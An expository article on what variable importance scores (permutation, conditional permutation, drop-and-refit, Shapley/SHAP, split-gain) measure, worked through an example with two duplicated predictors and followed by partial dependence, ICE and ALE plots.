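# What variable importance scores say about a model, and what duplicated predictors do to them

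## What an importance score is and what people ask of it

An importance score, which statisticians also call variable importance or feature importance, is a single number for how much one input of a predictive model matters. A hospital that predicts from nineteen measurements which hepatitis patients will survive can compute a score for each measurement and sort the scores to see which measurements seem to matter most. Most software for fitting models will produce the scores on request, but it is harder to know what they measure. There are several ways to calculate a score and several things people hope to learn from it, and the calculation does not always measure what people want to know. The mismatch is worst when two inputs carry the same information.

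### The vocabulary

*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes a 1970s project to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead, early enough for useful health alerts. The outcome, or quantity to predict, was the next day's ozone level. The predictors, the columns of numbers available beforehand, were more than 450 weather variables covering seven years. A model is a formula or procedure that turns one row of predictors into a prediction. Training adjusts parts of the model, such as the coefficients of a linear regression, to bring its predictions close to the known outcomes. The result is a fitted model, a function that always gives the same prediction for the same row.

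The usual measure of a miss is squared error, the square of the difference between outcome and prediction, averaged over rows. A prediction of 11 where the truth is 14 has a squared error of 9, and a miss twice as large costs four times as much. Because a flexible model can come close to its training outcomes by more or less memorising them, analysts judge it on a test set, rows that played no part in the training. The ozone project trained on the first five years and kept the last two for testing. (It failed. The final model raised too many false alarms.)

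Many training methods also make random choices. A neural network starts from random weights, and other methods work on random samples of the rows or the predictors. The random seed is a number that fixes all these choices, so a second run with the same seed gives the same fitted model. *Variable Importance Plots* (Greenwell and Boehmke, 2020) sets a seed before each random fit for this reason. A different seed can give a very different model. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three predictors, starting from new random weights each time. He found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, and each gave a different picture of the data.

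### Where the scores came from

Importance scores predate random forests, the models that made them popular. A decision tree predicts by sending a row through a series of yes-or-no splits, each on one predictor. By 1984, Breiman and three co-authors had a score for trees that added up the improvement in fit from every split using a given predictor. Anyone can read a small tree without such a score, so the need became pressing only with forests. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, grew a hundred or more trees on random samples of the rows, with a random choice of predictors at each split, and let the trees vote. This improved accuracy a great deal. On one standard letter-recognition task, a single tree misclassified 12.4% of the test cases and a forest 3.4%. In an essay that year arguing for putting prediction ahead of explanation, Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability, and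 gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability.

Breiman called a forest "impenetrable" and thought that unacceptable in, for example, the analysis of medical experiments. To see which predictors mattered, he took the rows that a tree had not used in training, shuffled the values of one predictor among them, and measured how much more often the forest was wrong. He tried this on the voting records of 435 members of Congress, using sixteen yes-or-no votes to predict party. Shuffling one vote tripled the error, and a forest using that vote alone did about as well as a forest using all sixteen. Breiman called the approach "only a beginning", but it caught on as one of many attempts to "X-ray the black box". Hooker and Mentch (2019) quote that phrase in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, where they argue that shuffling misleads badly when predictors are correlated. Breiman himself,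 replying to critics of his essay, conceded that importance "does not yet have a satisfactory theoretical definition".

### Three questions

One reason a definition is hard to find is that people who ask whether a predictor is important may want to know any of these:

- What does this fitted model rely on?
- What would any good model of these data need?
- What matters in the world?

An engineer deciding which sensor to duplicate and an auditor who suspects that a court's risk score depends on race are both asking about reliance. They want to know how much one particular model, good or bad, relies on an input, and they can find out by changing that input and measuring the effect on the predictions or the error. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, call this extrinsic importance. It can have very little to do with the subject being modeled.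 Greenwell and Boehmke warn that in a model that predicts badly, a worthless predictor may still rank high because the others rank lower.

A researcher who wants to shorten next year's questionnaire has a different worry, namely whether anyone could predict as well without a given item. Zhao and Williamson define the matching quantity, intrinsic importance, without mentioning any fitted model. Take the best possible prediction function that uses all the predictors and the best possible one that must do without predictor j, and compare their expected errors in the whole population:

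intrinsic importance of j = error of the best function without j − error of the best function with everything

The intrinsic importance of j is never negative, because the best function of all the predictors can ignore j. In practice the best possible functions are unknown, so an analyst trains one model with j and one without, and takes the difference in their performance. Zhao and Williamson show that under squared error, leaving aside the chance variation of a finite test set, this difference exceeds the intrinsic importance by the shortfall of the model without j minus the shortfall of the full model. Each model's shortfall is how much worse it performs than the best possible function of the same predictors. Poor training of the smaller model therefore inflates the apparent importance of j, and poor training of the full model shrinks it. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation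 Models* (2026) calls such a gap between population and fitted procedure "model error", and gives the example of a linear model that misses a nonlinear relationship.

Breiman's first paper on forests includes a case in which a forest relied on a predictor it barely needed. In data on diabetes, shuffling ranked predictor 2 as by far the most important, followed by predictors 8 and 6. A forest with predictor 2 alone had an error of 29.7%, against 23.1% with all eight. Adding predictor 8 reduced the error only to 29.4%, while adding the lower-ranked predictor 6 instead reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to predictor 8 carrying some of the same information as predictor 2. The full forest used both, so shuffling either one raised its error, but predictor 8 added almost nothing to a forest that already had predictor 2.

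Whether "any good model" needs a predictor depends on the kind of model. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome equals the square of x1 and the data also include a column x2 that already contains that square. A flexible model can compute the square from x1 and doesn't need x2, but a linear model can't, so it fails without x2.

Another approach looks at all the good models of a given kind. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define these as the models whose error is within a small margin of a benchmark, such as the best model's error. They call this collection a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently, and they report the lowest and highest reliance on a predictor within it. If even the lowest is substantial, every good model of that kind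 relies on the predictor. They applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, whose formula they could not inspect. They modelled its published scores and concluded from the range of reliance that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors. This inference holds only if some model in the set relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, an assumption they state openly.

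A predictor matters in the world if changing it would change the outcome. Its usefulness for prediction is a poor guide to this. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which x determines m and m determines y. Here x is a cause of y, but it adds no information about y once m is known, so a good predictive model can drop it. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), which proposes its own importance score, cautions against reading such scores as causal effects when the model comes from observational data, because causes missing from the data distort the scores. Zhao and Hastie, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, list a good predictive model as only the first of three requirements for a causal reading.

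All three answers can differ in a single lending example. In a published comment on Breiman's essay, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring firm Fair, Isaac described a case in which he had 36 characteristics for each customer. A typical characteristic in credit scoring is the number of times in the past six months that the customer was more than two months behind. To his surprise, all the models he fitted with anywhere from 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on the test set, so he kept the one with 27. The 36-characteristic model uses a characteristic he left out, and editing it in a customer's file can change the credit score. The lender doesn't need that characteristic, since the smaller model predicts just as well. Its effect on default in the world is a separate matter. If it is a record of late payments, deleting the record improves the score but doesn't change the customer's ability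 to pay. If it is the loss of a job, it may well cause default and still add nothing to a model that already includes the missed payments that followed.

### Two copies of one signal

A small artificial data set makes it possible to work all this out by hand. Let the outcome be

y = 2z + x3 + noise

where z, x3 and the noise are independent of one another, each with average 0 and variance 1. The data have no column called z. They have two columns, x1 and x2, that both contain it exactly. One can picture a single thermometer with two cables, each feeding its own column.

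Now pick any number w and consider the model

f = w·x1 + (2 − w)·x2 + x3

In every row x1 and x2 both equal z, so the first two terms add up to 2z and w drops out. The prediction is 2z + x3 for any w, so the only error is the noise, and the average squared error is 1, the lowest any model can achieve. More data would not help anyone choose between these models, and neither would a test set in which the two copies also agree. The value of w that training ends at depends on the algorithm and sometimes on the random seed.

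The choice of w can still matter, because models that agree on every row of the data can be different functions. Raskutti and colleagues illustrate this with a model that adds half of x1 to half of x2, where the two predictors are again identical copies. The model gives 0 at x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, and 1 at x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, so it depends on x1 even though x1 adds nothing to what x2 already provides. No row in the data pairs a 2 with a 0, but a faulty cable can produce that pair.

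Suppose the feed for x1 fails and the column reads zero, while x2 and x3 arrive as before. The prediction becomes (2 − w)·z + x3. The outcome is still 2z + x3 + noise, so the model's error is w·z + noise. The square of w·z averages w², the square of the noise averages 1, and their cross term averages zero because z and the noise are independent. The average squared error therefore rises by w², from 1 to 1 + w². By the same reasoning, a failure of x2 alone would raise it by (2 − w)².

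| w | Squared error, both feeds working | Feed for x1 reads zero | Feed for x2 reads zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

With w = 2, losing x1 raises the error by 4, bringing it close to the 6 that results from guessing zero every time. With w = 1 the error rises by 1, and with w = 0 it doesn't change. w can also lie outside this range. At w = 50 the model puts a weight of 50 on x1 and −48 on its copy. It predicts well while both feeds work, but its average error is 2,501 when the x1 feed fails.

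An engineer who has to decide which cable to protect therefore needs to know w, and measuring accuracy on the original data cannot reveal it. Someone who only wants good predictions needs just one of the two columns, and either will do. The temperature z drives the outcome y, and a fault that drops x1 to zero changes neither of them.

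## What each kind of score measures

Removing x1 from the model's input and recording the rise in error gives a crude importance score. Bladen and Cutler (2024) call this procedure drop-and-predict and compare it with better-known ones in *Assessing agreement between permutation and dropout variable importance methods*. They remove a predictor by setting its column to its central value. Most other scores also measure the loss from removing a predictor, but they remove it in different ways. In the thermometer data, that difference is enough to rank x3 above the two copies, below them or level with them. Split-gain importance, which exists only for trees, is instead calculated from the record of the training.

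### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance is Breiman's shuffling score, here with both errors measured on test rows:

permutation importance of j = error with column j shuffled − error with the data intact

Permutation importance doesn't require retraining, so it works with any model and takes little time. In *Beware Default Random Forest Importances*, Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues (2018) needed about a second to compute it for 9,660 New York apartment listings with four predictors. The score depends partly on how the values happen to be shuffled, so analysts often average over several shuffles. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) used 50 shuffles in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*.

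In the running example, shuffling x1 gives each row a value z′ from some other row. The prediction becomes w·z′ + (2 − w)·z + x3 while the outcome is still 2z + x3 + noise, so the model is off by w(z − z′) + noise. Since z and z′ are independent and each has variance 1, their squared difference averages 2, and the mean squared error rises by 2w². By the same steps, x2 scores 2(2 − w)², and x3, whose coefficient is 1, scores 2. At w = 2, x1 scores 8, x2 scores 0 and x3 scores 2. At w = 1, all three score 2.

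The scores for the copies are exactly twice the increases in error from a dead feed. A dead feed reads zero, which is the average of z, so the mean squared difference between zero and the true reading is the variance of z. A reading taken from another row also varies, which doubles the mean squared difference. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025) uses the general fact that the variance of any quantity is half the mean squared difference between two independent draws of it.

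Permutation importance can be large for a predictor that has nothing to do with the outcome. Ewald and colleagues give the case of an outcome that is pure noise with variance 1, a predictor x1, its copy x2, and the model x1 − x2. The copies cancel in every row, so the model always predicts 0, which is the best anyone can do. Shuffling x1 destroys the cancellation, and the error rises from 1 to 3. The same thing happened in a model they trained on 7,000 simulated rows. Two nearly identical predictors were unrelated to the outcome, but the fitted linear model contained 0.36 times one minus 0.36 times the other, and permutation importance marked both as relevant. As a description of that model the result is fair, because its predictions really would suffer if the two columns came apart. As a finding about the outcome it is wrong. (Shuffled rows can also lie far from anything in the training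 data, which is why Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reject unrestricted shuffling altogether.)

### Shuffling within the limits set by the other predictors

In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) developed conditional permutation importance for forests, which preserves the relations among the predictors. It uses the same subtraction as before, but the new value for column j has to be plausible given the rest of the row. For example, if the row describes a studio flat, the new number of bedrooms will not be five.

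*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) describes one way to draw such values. The analyst trains a second model to predict column j from the other predictors, takes its prediction for the row, and adds a random residual, which is the amount by which the second model missed in some other row. This is valid only if the residuals have the same distribution whatever values the other predictors take.

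Given x2, only one value of x1 is possible, and the row already has it, so the conditional draw leaves the error unchanged and x1 scores 0. The same is true of x2. The third predictor, x3, is independent of the copies, so a conditional draw of x3 is an ordinary shuffle, and its score is again 2. These scores are the same for every w.

### Removing a column and training again

Drop-and-refit importance is the with-and-without comparison that analysts use to estimate intrinsic importance. They train the same algorithm both times and measure the errors on test rows:

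drop-and-refit importance of j = error of the model trained without j − error of the model trained with everything

Retraining the model once per predictor is slow. On the apartment listings, retraining took Parr and colleagues 20 seconds and shuffling took one second. With large models, the difference can be days. They used the same random seed for every fit so that chance differences in training wouldn't affect the comparison.

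A model retrained without x1 can give x2 a coefficient of 2 and predict as well as before, so x1 scores 0. By symmetry, x2 also scores 0. Without x3, the best prediction is 2z, which leaves x3 + noise unexplained. This remainder has variance 2, so the error rises by 1 and x3 scores 1.

Parr and colleagues produced the two zeros with real data on New York rents. Longitude was the most important predictor by drop-and-refit importance, in a forest that explained 85% of the variance. When they duplicated the longitude column, both copies scored zero. Permutation importance on the same data gave each copy roughly half of the original score. The zeros mean only that either column can be removed without making the model less accurate, as long as the other stays, and are not evidence that location is irrelevant to rent.

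### Why one score is twice the other

Conditional permutation gives x3 a score of 2 and refitting gives it 1, although both methods remove the same information. The retrained model has no x3 and in effect uses its average, so the error contains the scatter of x3 once. After a conditional shuffle, the old model uses a random x3 from another row, so the error contains the scatter of both the true value and the false one. Du and colleagues prove that the ratio is exactly 2 for squared error when the model is the best possible function of its predictors. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove the same and add an intermediate case, in which the analyst draws n conditional values for each row and averages the n predictions before computing the error. The false values then contribute only 1/n as much scatter, and the error rises by (1 + 1/n) times the refitting score. This factor is 2 for one draw and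 1.1 for ten, and with very many draws the two methods agree.

Apart from a factor of one half, both methods estimate what Zhao and Williamson call intrinsic importance. Du and colleagues include the factor in their definition and Hooker and Mentch leave it out, so anyone comparing scores from two programs should check which definition each program uses.

In practice, the choice between refitting and conditional permutation depends on which models are easier to estimate. Refitting needs a new model of the outcome for each predictor, while conditional permutation needs a model of each predictor given the others, which may be simple even when the outcome is complicated. Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that, given enough data, conditional permutation scores an unneeded predictor at zero if either the model of the outcome or the model of the predictor is right. The two methods' scores can differ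 when error is not measured as squared error.

With squared error, importance scores can also miss a predictor that affects the outcome. Ewald and colleagues describe an outcome whose average depends on one predictor and whose spread depends on another. The best prediction under squared error is the average, so the best model doesn't depend on the predictor that controls the spread, and every score that perturbs the model's inputs is zero for that predictor.

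### Formulas for linear models

For linear regression Hooker and Mentch derive all three scores in closed form. Let βj be the fitted coefficient of predictor j. Let its leftover variance be the part of its variance that a linear prediction from the other predictors cannot account for. Averaged over rows, the scores are:

- permutation: 2 × βj² × variance of predictor j
- conditional permutation: 2 × βj² × leftover variance of predictor j
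- drop-and-refit: βj² × leftover variance of predictor j

The first formula holds because a shuffle changes each prediction by βj times the gap between the predictor's old and new values, and the mean square of that gap is twice the predictor's variance. The cross term between this change and the model's original errors averages to zero because least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with every predictor.

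Conditional permutation works in the same way, except that the new value keeps the part of predictor j that the others determine, so only the leftover part varies. For refitting, one can split predictor j into the part that the other predictors determine and the leftover. When the column disappears, the other coefficients adjust and take over the first part completely. What the model loses is βj times the leftover. (The refitting formula also has a small error from estimating the coefficients, which fades as the number of rows grows. Both conditional formulas assume that the predictors relate to one another linearly.)

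In the thermometer data, x1 has coefficient w, variance 1 and leftover variance 0. Putting these values into the three formulas gives the scores above. All three include the coefficient, but two of them multiply it by zero.

Bladen and Cutler's simulation shows how much permutation and refitting scores can differ when predictors are correlated but not identical. They gave twelve predictors the same variance and correlated four of them with one another at 0.95. Both the correlated group and the independent group contained predictors with true coefficients of 5, 5 and 2. They fitted a linear regression on 1,000 rows and scored it on another 1,000. The square roots of the permutation scores, which are on the same scale as the coefficients, correlated perfectly with them. Refitting scores correlated perfectly with the t-statistics, which divide each coefficient by the uncertainty of its estimate.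 The two kinds of score correlated with each other at only about 0.7. When all predictors were independent and the noise was low, every method agreed almost exactly.

The disagreement comes from the small leftover variance of the correlated predictors, about 0.066 each in their design, which lowers the refitting score but not the permutation score. By the formulas, a correlated predictor with a coefficient of 5 has a permutation score of 50, the same as an independent predictor with that coefficient. Its refitting score is about 1.7, compared with 25 for the independent predictor. Even an independent predictor with a coefficient of only 2 has a higher refitting score, 4.

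### Shapley values

Removing one column at a time gives copies no credit, because each stands in for the other. Shapley values avoid this by also counting what a predictor contributes when its copy is absent. The idea comes from a 1953 rule by Lloyd Shapley for dividing the earnings of a team. Let the members join in some order, credit each one with the rise in earnings at the moment of joining, and average over all possible orders. With predictors as the members and v(S) as the worth of a set S of predictors, the share of predictor j is

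φj = average over all orders of [v(S and j together) − v(S)]

where S is the set of predictors that come before j in the order. Software usually works with sets instead of orders. Among d predictors, a particular set S of size s comes immediately before j in a fraction s!(d − s − 1)!/d! of the orders, so the same share is the sum over all sets S of that fraction times v(S and j together) − v(S).

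Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, members who contribute equally to every group get equal shares, a member who never contributes gets nothing, and a member's share in two games combined is the sum of their shares in each. The rule works for any definition of worth, and people use the name "Shapley importance" for scores that define worth in quite different ways.

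Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, define the worth of S as explained variance, the variance of the best prediction that uses only the predictors in S. In the running example, x1 alone, x2 alone, and both together each give the prediction 2z, with variance 4. Adding x3 to any set raises its worth by 1. In half of all orders x1 comes before x2 and adds 4, and in the other half it adds nothing, so its share is 2. The shares of x1, x2 and x3 are 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5, the variance of 2z + x3.

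Copies receive equal shares of explained variance, whatever the function. Owen and Prieur prove this by noting that knowing one copy is the same as knowing the other, so both contribute equally when added to any set S. By the second of Shapley's properties, their shares are then equal. The same holds for any two predictors that determine each other. In their example, the function is 1,000,000·x1 + x2, where x1 is itself a million times x2. The two shares are equal despite x1's much larger coefficient, because the function can be written in terms of either predictor alone.

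The same logic gives credit to predictors that the function doesn't use but that correlate with ones it does. If the function is x1, with variance 1, and x2 is a normally distributed variable that correlates with x1 at 0.6, x2 gets a share of 0.18 and x1 gets 0.82. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls such credit undesirable, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that x2 could be deleted without any loss. A positive share therefore means that a predictor carries information about the outcome, but another predictor may carry the same information. The shares also take a lot of computation. With 20 predictors there are more than a million sets to evaluate, so practical programs evaluate only a sample of them.

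### SHAP and the missing inputs

SHAP divides a single prediction among the predictors, rather than a variance over the whole population. For one row, the worth of a set S of predictors is the model's average output when only the predictors in S are known. The model needs a value in every column, so the analyst has to fill in the rest. Marginal SHAP takes the missing values from randomly chosen rows, regardless of the known values. Conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given the known values.

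For a row with z = 1.5 and x3 = −1, the model with w = 2, which is 2·x1 + x3, predicts 2. Its average prediction is 0, so SHAP divides 2 units among the predictors. Under marginal filling-in, learning x1 moves the average output by 2 × 1.5 = 3, no matter which other predictors are already known. Learning x2 moves it by 0 and learning x3 moves it by −1, so the scores are 3, 0 and −1. For any linear model, marginal SHAP gives each predictor its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. For general w, these scores are w·z, (2 − w)·z and x3.

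Under conditional filling-in, someone who learns that x2 is 1.5 also knows that x1 is 1.5. The average output therefore moves by 3 as soon as either copy is known, and learning the second copy doesn't move it further. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a score of 1.5, and x3 gets −1. In general, the scores are z, z and x3, which don't depend on w.

Users commonly average the absolute SHAP values over all rows to get one number per predictor. This average depends on the shape of the predictors' distributions. If z and x3 have standard normal distributions, their average absolute size is about 0.80. For w between 0 and 2, marginal SHAP then gives 0.80w, 0.80(2 − w) and 0.80, and conditional SHAP gives 0.80 for all three predictors.

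Conditional SHAP gives x3 the same score as each copy, but x3's share of explained variance is only half of each copy's, because the variance version squares the contribution before halving it. SHAP halves the contribution 2z, which leaves z for each copy, and z has the same typical size as x3. The variance version squares 2z, which gives 4 on average, and then halves that, leaving 2 for each copy, compared with 1 for x3.

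Shapley's rule can also divide the model's performance among the predictors. Ewald and colleagues review such a score, SAGE, in which the worth of S is how much the error falls when the model is given the predictors in S. With conditional filling-in, the scores here are 2, 2 and 1, the same as in the division of explained variance. With marginal filling-in, they are 2w, 4 − 2w and 1. The total is still 5, but at w = 50 the scores are 100, −96 and 1. Negative scores also occur in practice, as in the linear model with the cancelling terms, where marginal SAGE gave most predictors a negative score.

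### The scores side by side

Each cell lists the scores in the order x1, x2, x3. The SHAP rows assume normal distributions and w between 0 and 2.

| Score | Any w | w = 2 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2w², 2(2 − w)², 2 | 8, 0, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Conditional permutation | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Drop-and-refit | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Shapley share of explained variance | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
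| Marginal SHAP, mean absolute value | 0.80w, 0.80(2 − w), 0.80 | 1.60, 0, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
| Conditional SHAP, mean absolute value | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |

Only permutation importance and marginal SHAP change with w, because both run the model on rows where x1 and x2 disagree, and w makes a difference only there. The other four scores use only rows where x1 and x2 agree. Permutation importance and marginal SHAP describe the fitted model, and an engineer deciding which cable to protect could use either.

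These numbers are all correct, but most of them would mislead someone who used them to answer the wrong question. At w = 1, permutation importance gives all three predictors the same score, although the temperature z accounts for four fifths of the explained variance. Conditional permutation and refitting rank x3 highest, although it accounts for only one fifth.

### Split-gain importance and its bias

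The table has no row for split-gain importance because a linear formula has no splits. When an algorithm grows a tree, it tries every predictor and every possible cut at each node and keeps the split that improves the fit most. In regression the improvement is the fall in squared error. Suppose four rows at a node have outcomes 1, 1, 5 and 5. Their average is 3 and the total squared error is 16. A split that separates the ones from the fives reduces this to 0, and the predictor that supplied the cut gets a credit of 16. For classification, the usual measure is Gini impurity, the chance that two rows drawn at random from the node belong to different classes. For an ensemble, as Greenwell and Boehmke explain, the score averages each tree's total credit over all the trees:

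split-gain importance of j = average over trees of (sum of the improvements at all nodes that split on j)

The algorithm already computes the improvements during training, so the score takes almost no extra computation. When Parr and colleagues wrote, it was the default for random forests in both R and scikit-learn, the main Python library for such models.

Importance scores often separate useful predictors from useless ones. Greenwell and Boehmke simulated 500 rows with ten predictors, only five of which affect the outcome, and trained a boosted model, which adds trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. The weakest of the five real predictors scored 0.068, and the best of the five useless ones scored 0.008. But all ten predictors were continuous variables with the same distribution, so the algorithm had about as many places to split each one.

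Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, tested how the number of possible cuts in a predictor affects its score. They generated 120 rows with a yes-or-no outcome and five predictors unrelated to it. One predictor was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. A fair score would be about the same for all five, but over 1,000 repetitions the average split-gain score was much higher for the continuous predictor and for those with many categories.

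A predictor with more categories gives the algorithm more chances to find a split that looks good by accident. Two categories allow one split, four unordered categories allow seven, and twenty allow more than half a million. The algorithm keeps the best split for each predictor, and the best of many chance results tends to beat a single one. If each split had a 5% chance of looking good by accident and the seven splits were independent, at least one would look good about 30% of the time. Splits on the same predictor overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still above 5%. The score then includes this accidental improvement because it is calculated on the same rows used to choose the split.

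Strobl and colleagues next made the two-category predictor informative, with a 30% chance of "yes" in one category and 70% in the other. It still did not stand out in the average split-gain scores, but permutation importance ranked it first in 93% of the repetitions. Permutation scores for useless predictors averaged about zero, but they varied most for the predictor with twenty categories, so that predictor could rank first by chance in a single analysis. When the signal was weaker, with chances of 45% and 55%, permutation importance identified the informative predictor 19% of the time, about as often as a random choice among the five would.

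Parr and colleagues observed the bias when they added a column of random numbers to the apartment listings and trained a forest to predict how much interest each listing would attract. Split-gain importance ranked the random column above the number of bedrooms and the number of bathrooms. The random column has a different value in almost every row, while the number of bedrooms takes only a handful of values. Permutation importance on the same forest ranked the random column last, and its drop-and-refit score was negative because the forest did better without it.

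As a remedy, Strobl and colleagues recommend building trees that choose each predictor with a statistical test that accounts for its number of categories, and sampling rows without replacement. In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) instead correct the split-gain score, and their version is nearly as fast to compute.

### Which score for which question

Current software generally leaves the choice of score to the user. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package offering most of these methods, cautions that they measure predictive importance under a particular way of disturbing or removing a predictor, not statistical dependence in general. The key below leaves out the question of what matters in the world because no score is enough to answer it alone.

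| Score | Question | Condition or caution |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | What does this fitted model rely on? | Includes reliance that shows only when related predictors come apart |
| Marginal SHAP | What does this fitted model rely on? | Measures movement in the predictions, accurate or not |
| Split-gain | What does this fitted model rely on? | Reflects the training rows and favours predictors with many distinct values |
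| Conditional permutation | What would any good model need? | The fitted model must itself be good |
| Drop-and-refit | What would any good model need? | Both fits must be good |
| Shapley share of explained variance | What would any good model need? (loosely) | Substitutes share the credit, so a positive score does not make a predictor indispensable |
| Conditional SHAP | What would any good model need? (loosely) | Substitutes share the credit, and the fitted model must be good |

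## What a score leaves out about how a variable is used

Even a well-chosen score measures only how much the model relies on a predictor, not how the prediction changes with it. A permutation importance of 2, for example, means that shuffling the predictor adds 2 to the squared error. The score can be the same whether the prediction rises with the predictor, falls with it, levels off, or moves in opposite directions for different people.

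### Four models with the same score

Let x have a standard normal distribution, with average 0 and variance 1, and let g be +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of x. One can think of x as the dose of a drug, measured from the usual dose, and of g as a gene variant that a patient has or lacks. Here are four models:

- linear: f = x
- U-shaped: f = (x² − 1)/√2
- step: f = sign(x), which is +1 when x is positive and −1 when it is negative
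- reversing: f = x·g

Suppose that each model is correct, so that the outcome is f plus independent noise. Shuffling x replaces it with a value x′ from another row, so the mean squared error rises by the average of [f(x, g) − f(x′, g)]². For a fixed g this is, as in the thermometer example, twice a variance. Therefore

permutation importance of x = 2 × (variance of f when g is fixed and x varies, averaged over g)

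In the linear model this variance is 1 by assumption. In the U-shaped model, x⁴ averages 3 and x² averages 1, so x² has variance 3 − 1 = 2, and dividing by √2 brings the variance down to 1. The step model's prediction averages 0 and its square is always 1, so its variance is 1. In the reversing model, fixing g leaves either x or −x, and both have variance 1. The permutation importance of x is therefore 2 in all four models. Refitting without x also gives all four the same score, because no model can then do better than predict 0 every time, which raises the error by 1 in each case.

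The models use the dose, x, in very different ways, so a doctor who had only the score would not know whose dose to increase. In the linear model, each extra unit of dose adds 1 to the prediction. In the U-shaped model, the prediction is lowest at the usual dose, so going from −2 to −1 lowers it by 2.12 and going from 1 to 2 raises it by the same amount. In the step model, raising the dose from −0.1 to 0.1 adds 2 to the prediction, but raising it further to 3 adds nothing. In the reversing model, a higher dose raises the prediction for patients with g = +1 and lowers it equally for the rest.

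In the reversing model, g also scores 2. For a fixed x, the prediction is x or −x with equal chance, so its variance is x², which averages 1. The simple sum x + g would produce the same two scores, even though in that model a higher dose has the same effect on everyone.

Adding the sign of the correlation between x and the outcome to the score would not help much, because that correlation is zero for both the U-shaped and the reversing model. A second number can at least reveal an interaction, meaning that the effect of one predictor depends on the value of another. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* reviews a pair of indices from the study of computer simulations. For independent predictors, the total effect of x is the averaged variance in the formula above, without the factor of 2. The main effect is found by averaging the predictions at each value of x and taking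 the variance of those averages. The total effect is 1 in all four models. The main effect is 1 in the linear, U-shaped and step models and 0 in the reversing model, where the two groups' predictions cancel at every dose. A gap between the two indices indicates an interaction, but the indices do not distinguish between a line, a U and a step.

### Plotting the response

To see the shape, analysts plot the prediction against the predictor. A partial dependence plot shows an average response. The analyst sets predictor j to the same value v in every row, leaves the other columns as they are, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values of v:

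PDj(v) = average over rows i of f(row i with predictor j set to v)

The textbook chapter *Interpretable Machine Learning* calculates the average predicted price at twenty values of living area in a model of house prices. Increasing living area from 334 to 584 square feet raises the average predicted price by about $700, while the same increase from 1,336 square feet raises it by about $8,800. An importance score for living area doesn't show this difference.

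Individual conditional expectation curves, or ICE curves, which *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) proposed, omit the averaging. Each row gets its own curve:

ICEi,j(v) = f(row i with predictor j set to v)

The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. *Interpretable Machine Learning* warns that averaging can hide differences between rows when interactions are strong, and that even the individual curves may need centring before the differences are visible. If the reversing model also contained a large term in a third predictor, its curves would start at scattered heights and be hard to compare. Subtracting each curve's value at one common point removes that scatter.

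Accumulated local effects, or ALE, build an average curve from small changes. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced them, and later developed them with Jingyu Zhu. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the range of predictor j into narrow intervals.
2. For each row, predict with j at the upper and lower ends of the interval that contains it, and take the difference.
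3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that it averages zero over the data.

For a smooth model and very narrow intervals, this becomes

ALEj(v) = integral up to v of (average slope of f in predictor j among rows where j = t) dt − constant

The method changes each row's value only within that row's own interval, so it avoids the unrealistic rows that partial dependence can create when predictors are correlated. It also needs only two predictions per row, compared with twenty for a partial dependence plot with twenty values.

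| Model | Permutation importance of x | Partial dependence and ALE | Individual curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | line with slope 1 | the same line for every row |
| U-shaped | 2 | a U with its lowest point at 0 | the same U for every row |
| Step | 2 | −1 below 0, +1 above | the same step for every row |
| Reversing | 2 | flat at 0 | half the lines rise, half fall, crossing at 0 |

The partial dependence entries follow from the definition. The linear, U-shaped and step models don't depend on g, so each row gives f(v), and so does the average. In the reversing model each row gives v·g, which averages zero because g does. For ALE, the slope is 1 in the linear model and √2·x in the U-shaped one, and adding up these slopes gives back the original curves. The slope of the step model is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so ALE has to be computed over intervals.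 The interval containing 0 contributes a difference of 2 and the others contribute nothing. In the reversing model the slope is g, which averages zero at every dose.

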